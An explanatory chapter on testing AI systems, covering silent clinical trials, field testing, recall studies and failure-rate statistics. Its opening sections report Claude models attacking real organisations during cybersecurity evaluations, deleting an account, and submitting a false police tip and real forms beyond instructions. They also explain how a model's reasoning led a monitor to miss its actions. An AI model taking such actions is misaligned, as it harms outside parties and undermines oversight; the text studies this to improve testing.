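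A model might also conclude that nothing in a test is real, so its actions can't hurt anyone. The test would then make the model look more dangerous than it is, unless the model draws the same conclusion about a real setting, as happened in 2026.

### Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company went through 141,006 runs and within a day had found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed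 the break-ins.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by Anthropic, describes all four. Each test asked a model to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. But an outside partner had built the environment, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left it connected to the internet. The instructions did not specify which systems the models could attack.

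The models ran for between 10 and 34 hours each:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model got into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to that of its fictional target. It downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped when it recognised that the system was real.
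- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, which made the task impossible. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times and also broke into outside systems.

These models were following an instruction to attack something, and they ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products, but attacking outsiders was still unintended. Anthropic's ordinary pre-release tests had not revealed this risk. They had never included a cybersecurity task that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

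### Whether the models acted because they took the setting for a simulation

In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise, and it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. By September it had changed its mind and regretted relying so heavily on the models' written reasoning.

One reason was that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence when shown it without the rest of the transcript. Anthropic showed each tool result separately to other copies of the model, which judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in its reasoning at only 1% of its steps.

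Anthropic then replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, with stronger evidence that the systems were real. The share of runs in which the model's reasoning mentioned that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time with or without the stronger evidence. Only an explicit statement that it had reached the public internet stopped it from publishing the package as planned, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of runs.

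Opus 4.7 responded to different information. Its reasoning already described the target as a real company, so further evidence of this made little difference:

| Information added before the replay | Runs in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| Notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| Note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

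These experiments edit a transcript in which the model has already gone a long way towards the attack, so the percentages don't apply to runs that start from the beginning. But they show that a tester can change what a model writes about its situation without changing what it does. A developer who wants to know whether test recognition affects the triage agent should therefore vary the clues and count the agent's actions, as well as read its reasoning.

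Anthropic also built a simulated version of the task and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. In every run where a model took such an action, it had correctly described at least part of the setting as fake in its reasoning.

This result has two possible explanations. If the models act harmfully because they think the setting is a simulation, they may be safer in real use than the percentages suggest. If they are already inclined to go ahead and call the setting fake to justify it, they may do the same on the real internet. The replays partly support the second explanation for Mythos 5, because evidence that the systems were real hardly changed its actions. The question is still open for the newer models. Opus 4.6 became more compliant when it suspected a test. Given these results,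 a developer can't correct for test recognition by simply adjusting the failure rate upwards.

The same reasoning can also mislead an automated grader. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the actions, their results and the user's messages, the monitor flagged about 50%. It would be sensible to grade the triage agent's runs both with and without its reasoning.

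### Unintended actions on live websites

The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from a different kind of test, which used the live internet on purpose. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* reports that Anthropic's review began with cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be offline and later widened to tests on real websites. In October the company published the results in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had run commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data behind a fee or an access restriction, and got around limits on a web-fetching tool. Anthropic considers the harm minimal and these cases much less severe than the break-ins.

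However, they are closer to what an ordinary agent might do. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a test in which Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to fill in forms but stop before the final submission. Haiku submitted several anyway because it expected another confirmation page. In another test, an unreleased model was supposed to use a practice copy of a government form. When the copy was no longer available, the model submitted the form on the real website. A triage agent that loses its connection to a practice queue could similarly start using the real queue if it has access.

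Anthropic noticed some of these cases late. The model sent the false tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. The police learned of it only when Anthropic notified them more than a week later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

### What changed after the incidents

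Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests in July and resumed them with new precautions, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Before the incidents, it had relied largely on the environment being configured correctly, and it usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A monitor now watches tests as they run. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the monitor blocks the action, ends the test and alerts a person.

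Outside partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards have to follow similar rules. Before every test, they check that the environment is sealed and have the model look for ways out under close supervision. They also confirm that the task has a solution, since a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for one outside the environment. Their instructions must state what the model may and may not touch, and must phrase these limits as commands ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). If someone has misconfigured the network, the command still applies, but the claim is false and gives the model a reason to think that whatever it finds is simulated.

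Clear instructions help, but Anthropic's results suggest they are not enough. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of the permitted scope immediately before a harmful step, the model stopped in 90% of replays. When three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the step, it stopped in only 40%. A rule given at the start of a 30-hour run might lose its effect in the same way, although a model that had the rule from the beginning might never start working towards the harmful step.

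In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its safeguards and monitoring work. It has also given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and staff for an investigation of the four break-ins. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the US government now requires AI companies to notify those affected by such incidents.

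### Realism and isolation

Cutting off internet access prevents a model from sending false tips during testing, but it also rules out the kind of test that revealed this behaviour. Testing Haiku 4.5 on an imitation website might not have shown that it would send a made-up statement to the police, particularly if the model had recognised the imitation. More realistic tests reveal more about real use, but they also allow the system to do more harm if they are connected to anything outside the test environment.

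Models can also escape a test environment that everyone intended to be isolated. OpenAI's models got out of a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw. In another test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Developers therefore need live monitoring and a way to stop a test, whether or not it is meant to be isolated.

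A test can get much of its realism from material that can't affect anyone. The hospital can give the triage agent real complaints with the names removed, an exact copy of its queue software, and a simulated pager system that draws on old logs. It should run the test on a network with no route to the wards, so that if the copy of the queue crashes, the agent can't move real patients instead. If the testers want to know how doctors respond to the agent's messages, they can recruit doctors who know about the test and give them separate pagers. Connecting the agent to the ordinary pagers would be more realistic, but the agent could then call a doctor away from a patient to see someone who doesn't exist.

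## Trials at the place of use and failures after release

A hospital can also test the triage assistant on patients now in its waiting room, as long as nobody there sees what it proposes. This is a silent trial, which some developers call shadow mode. The system runs on live cases at the place of use, but nobody acts on its output. A silent trial usually follows tests on stored or simulated cases. It doesn't need past conversations, so a hospital launching its first assistant can run one.

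### How a silent trial works

The hospital first connects the assistant to the real tablets and monitors, and stores its proposals where the nurses can't see them. The nurses assign urgency levels as usual. Later, a separate team compares the hidden proposals with what happened to the patients, such as whether they needed intensive care. It does this for all patients together and for each group of patients. The team also counts how often the assistant produced no proposal, or produced one after the nurse had already decided. The developer then fixes what went wrong and repeats the trial on new patients, because a fix that works for the first set may not work for the next.

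Hiding the output protects patients from a bad model and keeps the comparison fair. Suppose the assistant warns that a patient is about to collapse, and a nurse responds in time to prevent it. The records then show a warning and no collapse, which looks like a false alarm. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review, describes a study in which this kind of feedback made successful models appear to get worse. In a silent trial, the output can't change the outcome. The hospital must decide beforehand what the research team should do if it notices that the hidden output is level 1 for a patient the nurses have sent to wait.

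### The kidney-ultrasound model

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model for infants with hydronephrosis, kidney swelling that occurs when urine doesn't drain properly. Some cases resolve without treatment, while others need surgery to relieve an obstruction. Doctors usually repeat the ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and may add tests that involve radiation or a catheter. The model estimated from ultrasound images whether a kidney was obstructed. The researchers hoped it would spare some children the invasive tests and get others to surgery sooner.

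The model outputs a probability, so doctors must choose a threshold above which they classify a kidney as obstructed. A lower threshold catches more obstructed kidneys but also flags more unobstructed ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of obstructed kidneys caught against the share of unobstructed ones flagged, at every threshold. The area under this curve, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen obstructed kidney gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unobstructed one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of about 0.5 can mean either that a model ranks kidneys at random or that it gives every kidney the same score.

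The researchers had 1,643 kidney scans from 294 patients. The model's AUC was 0.90 on a random fifth of these, which they had held out. From August to December 2020 they ran a silent trial in which clinicians treated patients as usual while a separate team recorded the model's predictions for 523 new scans. The AUC fell to 0.50. The model flagged all 523 scans, but only 136 were of obstructed kidneys.

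Kwong and colleagues report a margin of error of practically zero for this 0.50. If the model had ranked the scans at random, the margin would have been about 0.06 in either direction, so it probably gave nearly every scan the same score.

Clinicians and engineers discussed what might have changed and proposed three explanations. The new patients were younger, with an average age of 35 weeks instead of 61. Right kidneys made up 42% of the obstructed ones, up from 36%. The images also looked different, even after the same processing. The team tried correcting for these changes:

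| Version of the model | Tested on | AUC | Obstructed kidneys caught | Unobstructed kidneys cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Held-out scans | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original | First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Age and side added | First silent trial | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Age and side added, image format restored | First silent trial | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Same, retrained with data from the first trial | Second silent trial | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

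The training images were JPEG files, but the trial images were PNG files. Putting the new images through the original processing steps helped only when the team also saved the results as JPEG files before loading them into the model. With this change, a version that used neither age nor side reached 0.84, so those two factors made almost no difference. Kwong and colleagues don't explain why the format mattered so much. One possibility is that some common software loads PNG files with brightness from 0 to 1 and JPEG files with brightness from 0 to 255. Every new image would then have been almost black compared with the training images, which would explain the identical scores.

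The shifts in age and side were real and medically plausible, but correcting for them alone would have left the model useless. A developer who finds a shift therefore has to check that correcting for it restores performance. It also helps to involve engineers, since a urologist has little reason to think about file formats.

The 0.85 in the table may be slightly too high, because the team found its fix by experimenting on the first trial's data. The second trial was a fairer test because it used 711 new scans, but the team had also retrained the model on more data by then, so we can't attribute the rise to 0.91 to the image format alone. Both trials took place at one hospital.

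In the second trial, the model caught about 73 of the 75 scans of obstructed kidneys but also flagged about 290 of the 636 others, so only about one flag in five was right, despite an AUC of 0.91. The team had accepted frequent false alarms when it set the threshold because it considered a missed obstruction particularly harmful. Some subgroup results rest on very few cases. The model caught every obstructed kidney in girls, but there were only six such scans.

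Besides testing accuracy, the team timed people with no training in the software, who needed less than a minute on average to get a prediction. Of 44 patients and families who answered a questionnaire, 77% said that what mattered most to them was knowing whether the child would need surgery, which the model predicts. About two-thirds supported the use of AI in their care, and some of the others worried that it would replace contact with the doctor.

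A smaller check might have found the main problem sooner. If the model really did give every scan the same score, a dozen images from the clinic's current system would have revealed it. A hospital should therefore run a few real cases through the whole system and look at the outputs before starting a silent trial. It could then use the months of the trial to look for failures that take hundreds of patients to detect.

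### What silent trials have measured

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) searched three databases for trials published from 2015 to 2025. Of the 891 articles it found, 75 described a silent trial. The great majority reported technical measures, such as the AUC or the share of positive predictions that were correct. Far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians at the site had established about the same patients, and those that did varied in thoroughness. The trial teams also gave relatively little attention to how people would use the system, or to the views of patients and staff.

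There are no formal guidelines for silent trials, which may be why they differ so much. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Tikhomirov says some trials focused on measures with no clinical use and others reported the bare minimum. Her co-author Melissa McCradden wants silent trials to become mandatory. She leads CANAIRI, an international project to write guidance for them, and also worked on the kidney model. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists several things a silent trial can determine besides accuracy, including the right threshold for each risk category, whether the system is fair to local groups of patients, and whether it fits the staff's workflow.

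The wider evidence on medical AI after development is limited. El Arab and colleagues screened 628 records up to February 2026 and kept 18 studies, mostly from high-income countries and with an emphasis on radiology. Only a few of the 18 monitored a system in live use. The selection must have been narrow, since the other review found 75 silent trials alone, so these studies are at best a sample of the evidence.

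Models that performed well in development often did worse in these studies, but there were exceptions. A model for blood-culture testing ran in real time with its output hidden, and its performance stayed stable even though the clinical context changed. Other studies found problems that a hospital could miss if it watched only the AUC during a silent trial. In one, a model's probabilities became less accurate while its ranking of patients stayed about the same. In another, the data changed in ways that mattered clinically without an obvious fall in overall performance.

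### How people respond to the output

A silent trial can't show how people respond to the output, because nobody sees it. Suppose that nurses working alone recognise 90% of urgent patients, that a silent trial finds that the triage assistant recognises 92%, and that their mistakes are independent. The same 92% result is compatible with two very different outcomes. If the nurses treat a patient as urgent whenever either they or the assistant would, they will catch 99.2% of urgent patients (1 − 0.10 × 0.08). If they do so only when both agree, they will catch 82.8% (0.90 × 0.92), which is fewer than they catch without the assistant.

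El Arab and colleagues describe one study that recorded a probable case of automation bias, in which a person accepts a machine's mistake. In another study, a language model helped people read brain scans faster and more accurately on average, but also led them to change some correct decisions to wrong ones.

The limitation is greater for agents. In a silent trial, nobody carries out the triage agent's proposals, so the trial, like a replayed shift, tests little beyond the first step.

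Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that used Google's AI system to detect diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes. Their early study, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, showed how much the system's usefulness can depend on the staff and the clinic. The system rejected about a fifth of the photographs, often because nurses had taken them in rooms that were too bright, and those patients had to see a specialist elsewhere. Slow internet connections also delayed results. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because a referral could mean a long and perhaps unnecessary journey.

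A silent trial in the same clinics could have revealed the rejected photographs and the slow connections, but it would not have shown that nurses steered patients away, since no patient would have had to travel because of a hidden result.

These difficulties were not apparent from the system's accuracy. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 patients in Thailand between December 2018 and March 2020. The system gave results and referral advice immediately, and it was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. As a precaution, a retina specialist also read every image. A hospital could use this arrangement as the stage after a silent trial. Nurses would see the triage assistant's proposals, and an experienced colleague would check each decision before it could delay anyone's care.

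### Field testing in NIST's ARIA programme

Chat applications need a similar stage, because developers can't foresee everything that people will ask or how they will react to the answers. In spring 2024, NIST launched ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). One of the programme's aims, according to NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024), is to close gaps in testing that make it hard to predict how AI will work in the real world. ARIA combines three levels of testing: model testing with a fixed set of prompts, red teaming by people who try to make the application break its rules, and field testing by people who try to get something done with it.

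*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on the pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications planned trips, planned meals or gave information about television series without spoilers. The television and meal tasks stood in for more serious ones. A spoiler represented private or dangerous information, and a meal that ignored somebody's allergy represented the risks of personalised advice.

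Field testers first chatted about a topic of their choice, then did each task for as long as they liked and filled in a questionnaire. The questions covered, for example, whether the answers were complete and how likely the tester was to cook the recommended meal. Seven annotators also labelled the 508 dialogues.

NIST then turned the labels and questionnaires into risk scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. It published three examples:

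| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television information | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The television application did worst in field testing. Its users gave it middling ratings for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, but they reported no spoilers. It may have avoided spoilers partly by leaving out information that users wanted. The model test for this task had only three prompts, and no fixed set of prompts can measure whether a user is satisfied.

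For the meal planner, the fixed prompts revealed the most risk. They included requests that ordinary users may rarely make, such as hamburgers for a person with coeliac disease and a meal that was "the more raw, the better". A developer relying on field testing alone would have thought this application much safer, so it is better to use the two methods together.

The overall scores come from a measurement tree, a method described in *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025). Each score in the tree summarises the results below it, using a rule the tree's designers choose. In these examples, the overall score is the worst of the scores for the three levels. If NIST had averaged them instead, the meal planner would have scored about 4.2 rather than 6.3. Greenberg and colleagues say the trees are better for describing one system than for comparing several, because they don't yet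 include measures of uncertainty. The three examples also involve different tasks, so their scores don't show that the trip planner is the safest application.

The pilot shows that the three levels can give quite different results, but it can't show whether field testing predicts failures after release, because it didn't follow the applications that far. Its testers also had little at stake, since they didn't have to eat the meal or take the trip. In September 2026 NIST published a planning manual for organisations that want to run such evaluations.

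### Driverless cars in a new city

Companies that run driverless taxis repeat their tests in each new city they enter. Waymo first drives its cars there with a specialist behind the wheel, compares their performance with that in the cities it already serves, and looks for local peculiarities. It then carries its own employees without a driver before opening the service to the public.

Waymo opened to the public in Austin, Texas, in March 2025. After the school year began in August, the city's school district recorded Waymo cars driving past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, which is illegal because children may be crossing the road. The district had counted about 20 cases by early December. In Atlanta, which Waymo had also entered that year, a car drove around a school bus while children were getting off. The federal road safety regulator opened an investigation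 in October.

In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles. It said that nobody had been injured. It had already installed an update in November, without the cars having to go back to a workshop. But the school district reported further cases after the update. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road near schools while children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo had refused. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, began its own inquiry.

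Every US state requires drivers to stop for school buses, so thinking of this condition took no special local knowledge, and Waymo had surely considered it. The cars may have failed only in some situations, such as when a bus stood at an unusual angle or traffic was moving around it. A test with a few typical buses would have missed those situations, which a school bus driver could have helped to list.

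The failure may also have happened in other cities before Austin and gone unnoticed. In Austin it was recorded because the district's buses carry cameras that film passing cars. A company entering a city should therefore find out who there already records the mistakes it is worried about, and arrange to see those records before it carries passengers. To calculate a failure rate, it would also need to know how many stopped buses its cars had met and handled correctly.

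### Whether testing before release reduces recalls

The Waymo case shows that failures can get past extensive testing, but not how many more there would have been without it. Researchers have compared products that had more testing with products that had less to find out whether testing helps. Medical devices suit this comparison because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes both a list of devices that use AI and a record of recalls. A recall may remove a device from use or only correct it, for example with a software update.

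Two studies used these records:

| | Lee and colleagues | Ren, Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Factor examined | No reported clinical validation | No information on whether there was a clinical study |
| Result | Odds ratio 2.8 | Hazard ratio 1.39 |
| 95% interval | 1.6 to 4.7 | 0.84 to 3.52 |

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025) compared devices by whether the FDA's public summaries reported any clinical validation, either on past data or in a new trial. The odds of recall (the number of devices recalled divided by the number not recalled) were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation. If 4% of devices with reported validation are recalled, for example, this odds ratio implies about 10% for the others.

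The 60 devices had 182 recall events, and 79 of these (43.4%) came within a year of the device's clearance for sale. Such early recalls suggest that many of the defects were present at release and that a better test might have found them. However, many of the devices were fairly new, so there had been little time for late recalls, which raises the share of early ones. Estimates that allow for this show that about 3.4% of devices had their first recall within a year, another 3.1% in the next two years and 1.7% in the two after that. The risk was still highest in the first year, at roughly twice the yearly rate of the next two.

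Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied how long each device was on sale before a recall. They found a hazard ratio of 1.39, meaning that at any given time, a device not yet recalled was 39% more likely to be recalled if information about clinical studies was missing than if the public record reported one. This is weaker support for testing because the interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no effect or even a slightly lower risk when information is missing. Ren and colleagues still count the result as a higher risk because they require only an 80% probability that the ratio is above 1. The support is also weaker because a company may have run a study that the public record doesn't mention.

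The study also had a separate group of devices known to have no clinical study, and comparing these with studied devices bears more directly on whether testing helps. Before any adjustment, the recall rates were 7.8% for devices without a study (17 of 218), 7.2% for those with missing information (13 of 180), and 2.6% for those with a study (13 of 505). The threefold difference between devices with and without a study resembles the result from Lee and colleagues, but most of it disappeared in the full analysis. For a typical device, the model estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, and the two intervals overlapped almost entirely.

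The full analysis may understate the effect of testing. With only 43 recalled devices and more than 30 factors, the researchers used a method that pulls uncertain effects towards zero, which guards against false discoveries but can shrink a real effect. They also adjusted for problems reported after the device went on sale. If poor testing leads to more of these problems and the problems lead to recalls, the adjustment hides part of the harm that poor testing does. The hazard ratio of 1.39 therefore weakly supports a benefit from testing and gives little reason to rule one out. The two studies also aren't independent, since both started from the FDA's list and must share many recalls.

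It is also unclear how many of the recalls had anything to do with AI. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, examined the causes manufacturers gave for 162 recalls of AI devices. They classed 75 (46%) as software problems, compared with 9% for all devices cleared in the same way. Manufacturers were still investigating another 37. The rest included faults in manufacturing and device design. Even a software problem may not involve the trained model, because a device can attach a correct result to the wrong patient's file.

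Devices that combine software with hardware made up about a quarter of those that Ren and colleagues studied but two-thirds of those recalled. Their hazard of recall was 4.45 times that of software alone, a much larger effect than that of missing studies. A clinical study of a scanner's diagnoses may not reveal that its power supply will overheat after two years. Conversely, a model that works badly at one hospital may never cause a recall if the hospital stops using it. Lee and colleagues found that 109 of their 182 recall events involved diagnostic or measurement errors, which clinical testing is more likely to catch, although a faulty sensor can also cause a measurement error.

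Several other differences between devices could explain the results:

- Companies with shares on the stock market made 53% of the devices that Lee and colleagues studied but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They may rush products to market, as the researchers suggest, or they may sell more units and so have more users to notice a defect. Neither study adjusted for the number of units in use.
- Lee and colleagues did not adjust for whether a device contained hardware. If devices with hardware were less likely to report a clinical study, this could account for some of the odds ratio of 2.8.
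- A company that pays for a clinical study may also be more careful in other ways, such as in how it writes and checks its software.
- Regulators may demand more evidence for riskier devices. This would make testing look less useful than it is, because the best-tested devices would also be the most likely to fail.

The studies also group together very different amounts of testing. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), the source of Ren and colleagues' device data, found reported clinical studies for 13 of the 43 recalled devices. Only four of these reports described the study's design, and two gave results by age group. A device tested on past scans from one hospital and a device tested on new patients in five countries could both count as having a study. Few devices have had the most demanding kind of test, which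 measures patient outcomes, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026).

The two studies provide limited evidence that clinical testing prevents later failures, but they can't show how many. Neither recorded whether a company had consulted domain experts, used data from another hospital or run a silent trial, so they don't test the practices of most interest here. Researchers could learn more by comparing versions of the same product from before and after its maker adopted one of these practices, and by counting failures per thousand uses instead of recalls.

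### The cost of finding a defect late

Developers often justify early testing by saying that it saves money. According to a common rule of thumb in software engineering, a defect that takes an hour to fix during design can take a hundred hours once the product is in use. If this were true, a hospital could justify an expensive silent trial by the repair costs it avoids, without counting any harm to patients it prevents.

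In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies and colleagues tested the belief that repair times rise steeply the longer a defect goes unfixed. They used records from 171 software projects carried out between 2006 and 2014, in which the teams had noted when they introduced each defect, when they removed it and how long the repair took. Defects that survived into later phases did not take consistently or substantially longer to fix than those the teams fixed soon after introducing them.

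The result doesn't settle the question for AI. All the teams followed the Team Software Process, a disciplined method with frequent reviews, which may have kept late repairs manageable. The projects also predate most of today's AI systems, which can need different kinds of repair. A programmer can correct a wrong line of code, but a model that relies on a scanner mark may need new data, new labels and retraining. The developer must then test everything again, since retraining can change behaviour that used to be correct. The effort required probably depends more on the type of defect than on when somebody finds it.

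Repair time also doesn't measure what happens to users before the repair. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o in April 2025, but by then many people had talked to the sycophantic version. The kidney model needed only an extra step in preparing its images, which would have been just as easy to add after release, but by then doctors could have received 387 false warnings that a child's kidney was obstructed.

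## How much a clean test result shows

Suppose the hospital fixes every problem it found in its simulations and silent trial, then runs the triage assistant on 3,000 new cases and finds no failures. The assistant may never fail, or it may fail too rarely to have done so in 3,000 cases. The hospital can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, but that limit depends on what counts as an independent trial and how the hospital chose the cases.

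### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the assistant fails on any one case. If the cases are independent, the chance that n of them all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

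By the rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate after 3,000 clean cases is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a hospital using the system on 200 patients a day could still have a failure every five days, and a chat service with a million uses a day could have 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, since the limit only excludes rates that would have made a clean result very unlikely. The difference between no failures and one is also smaller than it looks, because one failure in the 3,000 cases would have raised the limit only to about 1 in 630.

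Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful prompts. If a model passes them all, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%, or 1 in 174. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would still have a 59% chance of passing all 520. A clean result is therefore strong evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. By Kaur's figures, it is about 14 times as likely at a true failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%.

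The rule also assumes that the graders notice every failure. In the *FindTheFlaws* study, single clinicians caught 44% of flawed medical answers. If the hospital's graders did no better, 3,000 apparently clean cases would give a limit of about 1 in 440.

### Environments and expert sessions as trials

If the developer wants to sell the assistant to other hospitals, the number of cases is the wrong number to put into the formula. For a claim about new hospitals, each hospital is one trial. With so few trials the approximation 3/n is too rough, but the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n):

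| Randomly chosen hospitals, all passing | Share of all hospitals that could still fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

These limits are the same whether each hospital supplied 300 cases or 300,000. More cases make the result for each hospital more reliable, but they don't increase the number of hospitals tested. The same applies to other parts of the environment, so 3,000 complaints typed on one model of tablet provide a sample of only one tablet model.

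The figures in the table apply if the developer picked the hospitals at random from a large number. Hospitals that volunteer for a trial may have newer equipment or more staff than the rest. If so, ten passes are weak evidence about the hospitals that didn't volunteer.

Expert red teaming needs a similar correction. According to Kaur, an expert who tries 100 inputs, choosing each in light of the last answer, has run one trial, and a second trial would need a different expert starting afresh. But one such trial can be strong evidence. Suppose a session finds a serious failure in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. A session that finds nothing is then nine times as likely with an acceptable system as with an unsafe one (0.9 / 0.1). A developer using fixed prompts to distinguish a failure rate of 0.05% from one of 0.1% would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to get equally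 strong evidence. If the session found a "serious failure" in 85% of acceptable systems instead of 10%, a clean session would be only 1.5 times as likely with an acceptable system.

These percentages are illustrative, and few developers know their own. The hospital could estimate the first by giving several nurses a version of the assistant with a planted fault and counting how many find the fault. The second is harder to estimate because the hospital would need a version that everyone agrees is acceptable.

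### Clustering

Test sets often contain many variants of the same scenario, such as one chest-pain case reworded 50 times. If the assistant handles one wording correctly, it will probably handle the others, so each extra variant adds less information than a new scenario would. The within-scenario correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results are across variants of a scenario. At 0, they are no more similar than results from different scenarios, and at 1, the variants all pass or fail together.

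With m variants per scenario and n cases in total, the usual estimate of the equivalent number of independent cases is n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ). For 100 scenarios with 50 variants each and a correlation of 0.2:

5,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.2) = 5,000 / 10.8 ≈ 463

The rule of three then gives a limit of about 0.65% instead of 0.06%. Writing ten times as many variants of each scenario would raise the equivalent number of independent cases only to 496. Spreading the original 5,000 cases across 1,000 scenarios, with five variants each, would raise it to nearly 2,800.

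Kaur warns that using the reduced number is only an approximation, because the exact limit depends on how failures are spread over the scenarios. If a few scenarios fail about 20% of the time and the rest never do, the limit is about 0.6%. With the same correlation, the beta-binomial, a standard statistical model for clustered data, gives about 0.28%. The developer also can't measure the correlation from a run with no failures, and has to take it from earlier versions that did fail.

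Repeated answers to one prompt also form a cluster. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported a harmful answer to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers among all 1,640, a figure closer to what users would experience.

### Estimating what two teams missed

When testers do find failures, they can estimate how many remain from the overlap between two teams' lists. Suppose one team of nurses finds 24 distinct failures, another finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's failures (12 of 24). If its 20 failures are also half of all the failures, the total is 40. The teams have found 32 between them (24 + 20 − 12), so about eight remain.

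This method is called capture-recapture. Biologists use it to count animals, and software engineers have applied it to inspections of documents and code since 1992, according to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. With numbers this small, the estimate is uncertain even if the teams are independent. A standard formula gives a margin of about nine either way, so between zero and about 17 failures could remain.

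A more serious problem is that teams with similar training tend to find the same failures. Suppose ten of the 12 shared failures are so obvious that any team would find them. Of the less obvious ones, the first team found 14 and the second found ten, with two in common. The same calculation now gives 14 × 10 / 2 = 70 less obvious failures, or 80 in all. With the same lists, the estimated number of undiscovered failures rises from eight to 48.

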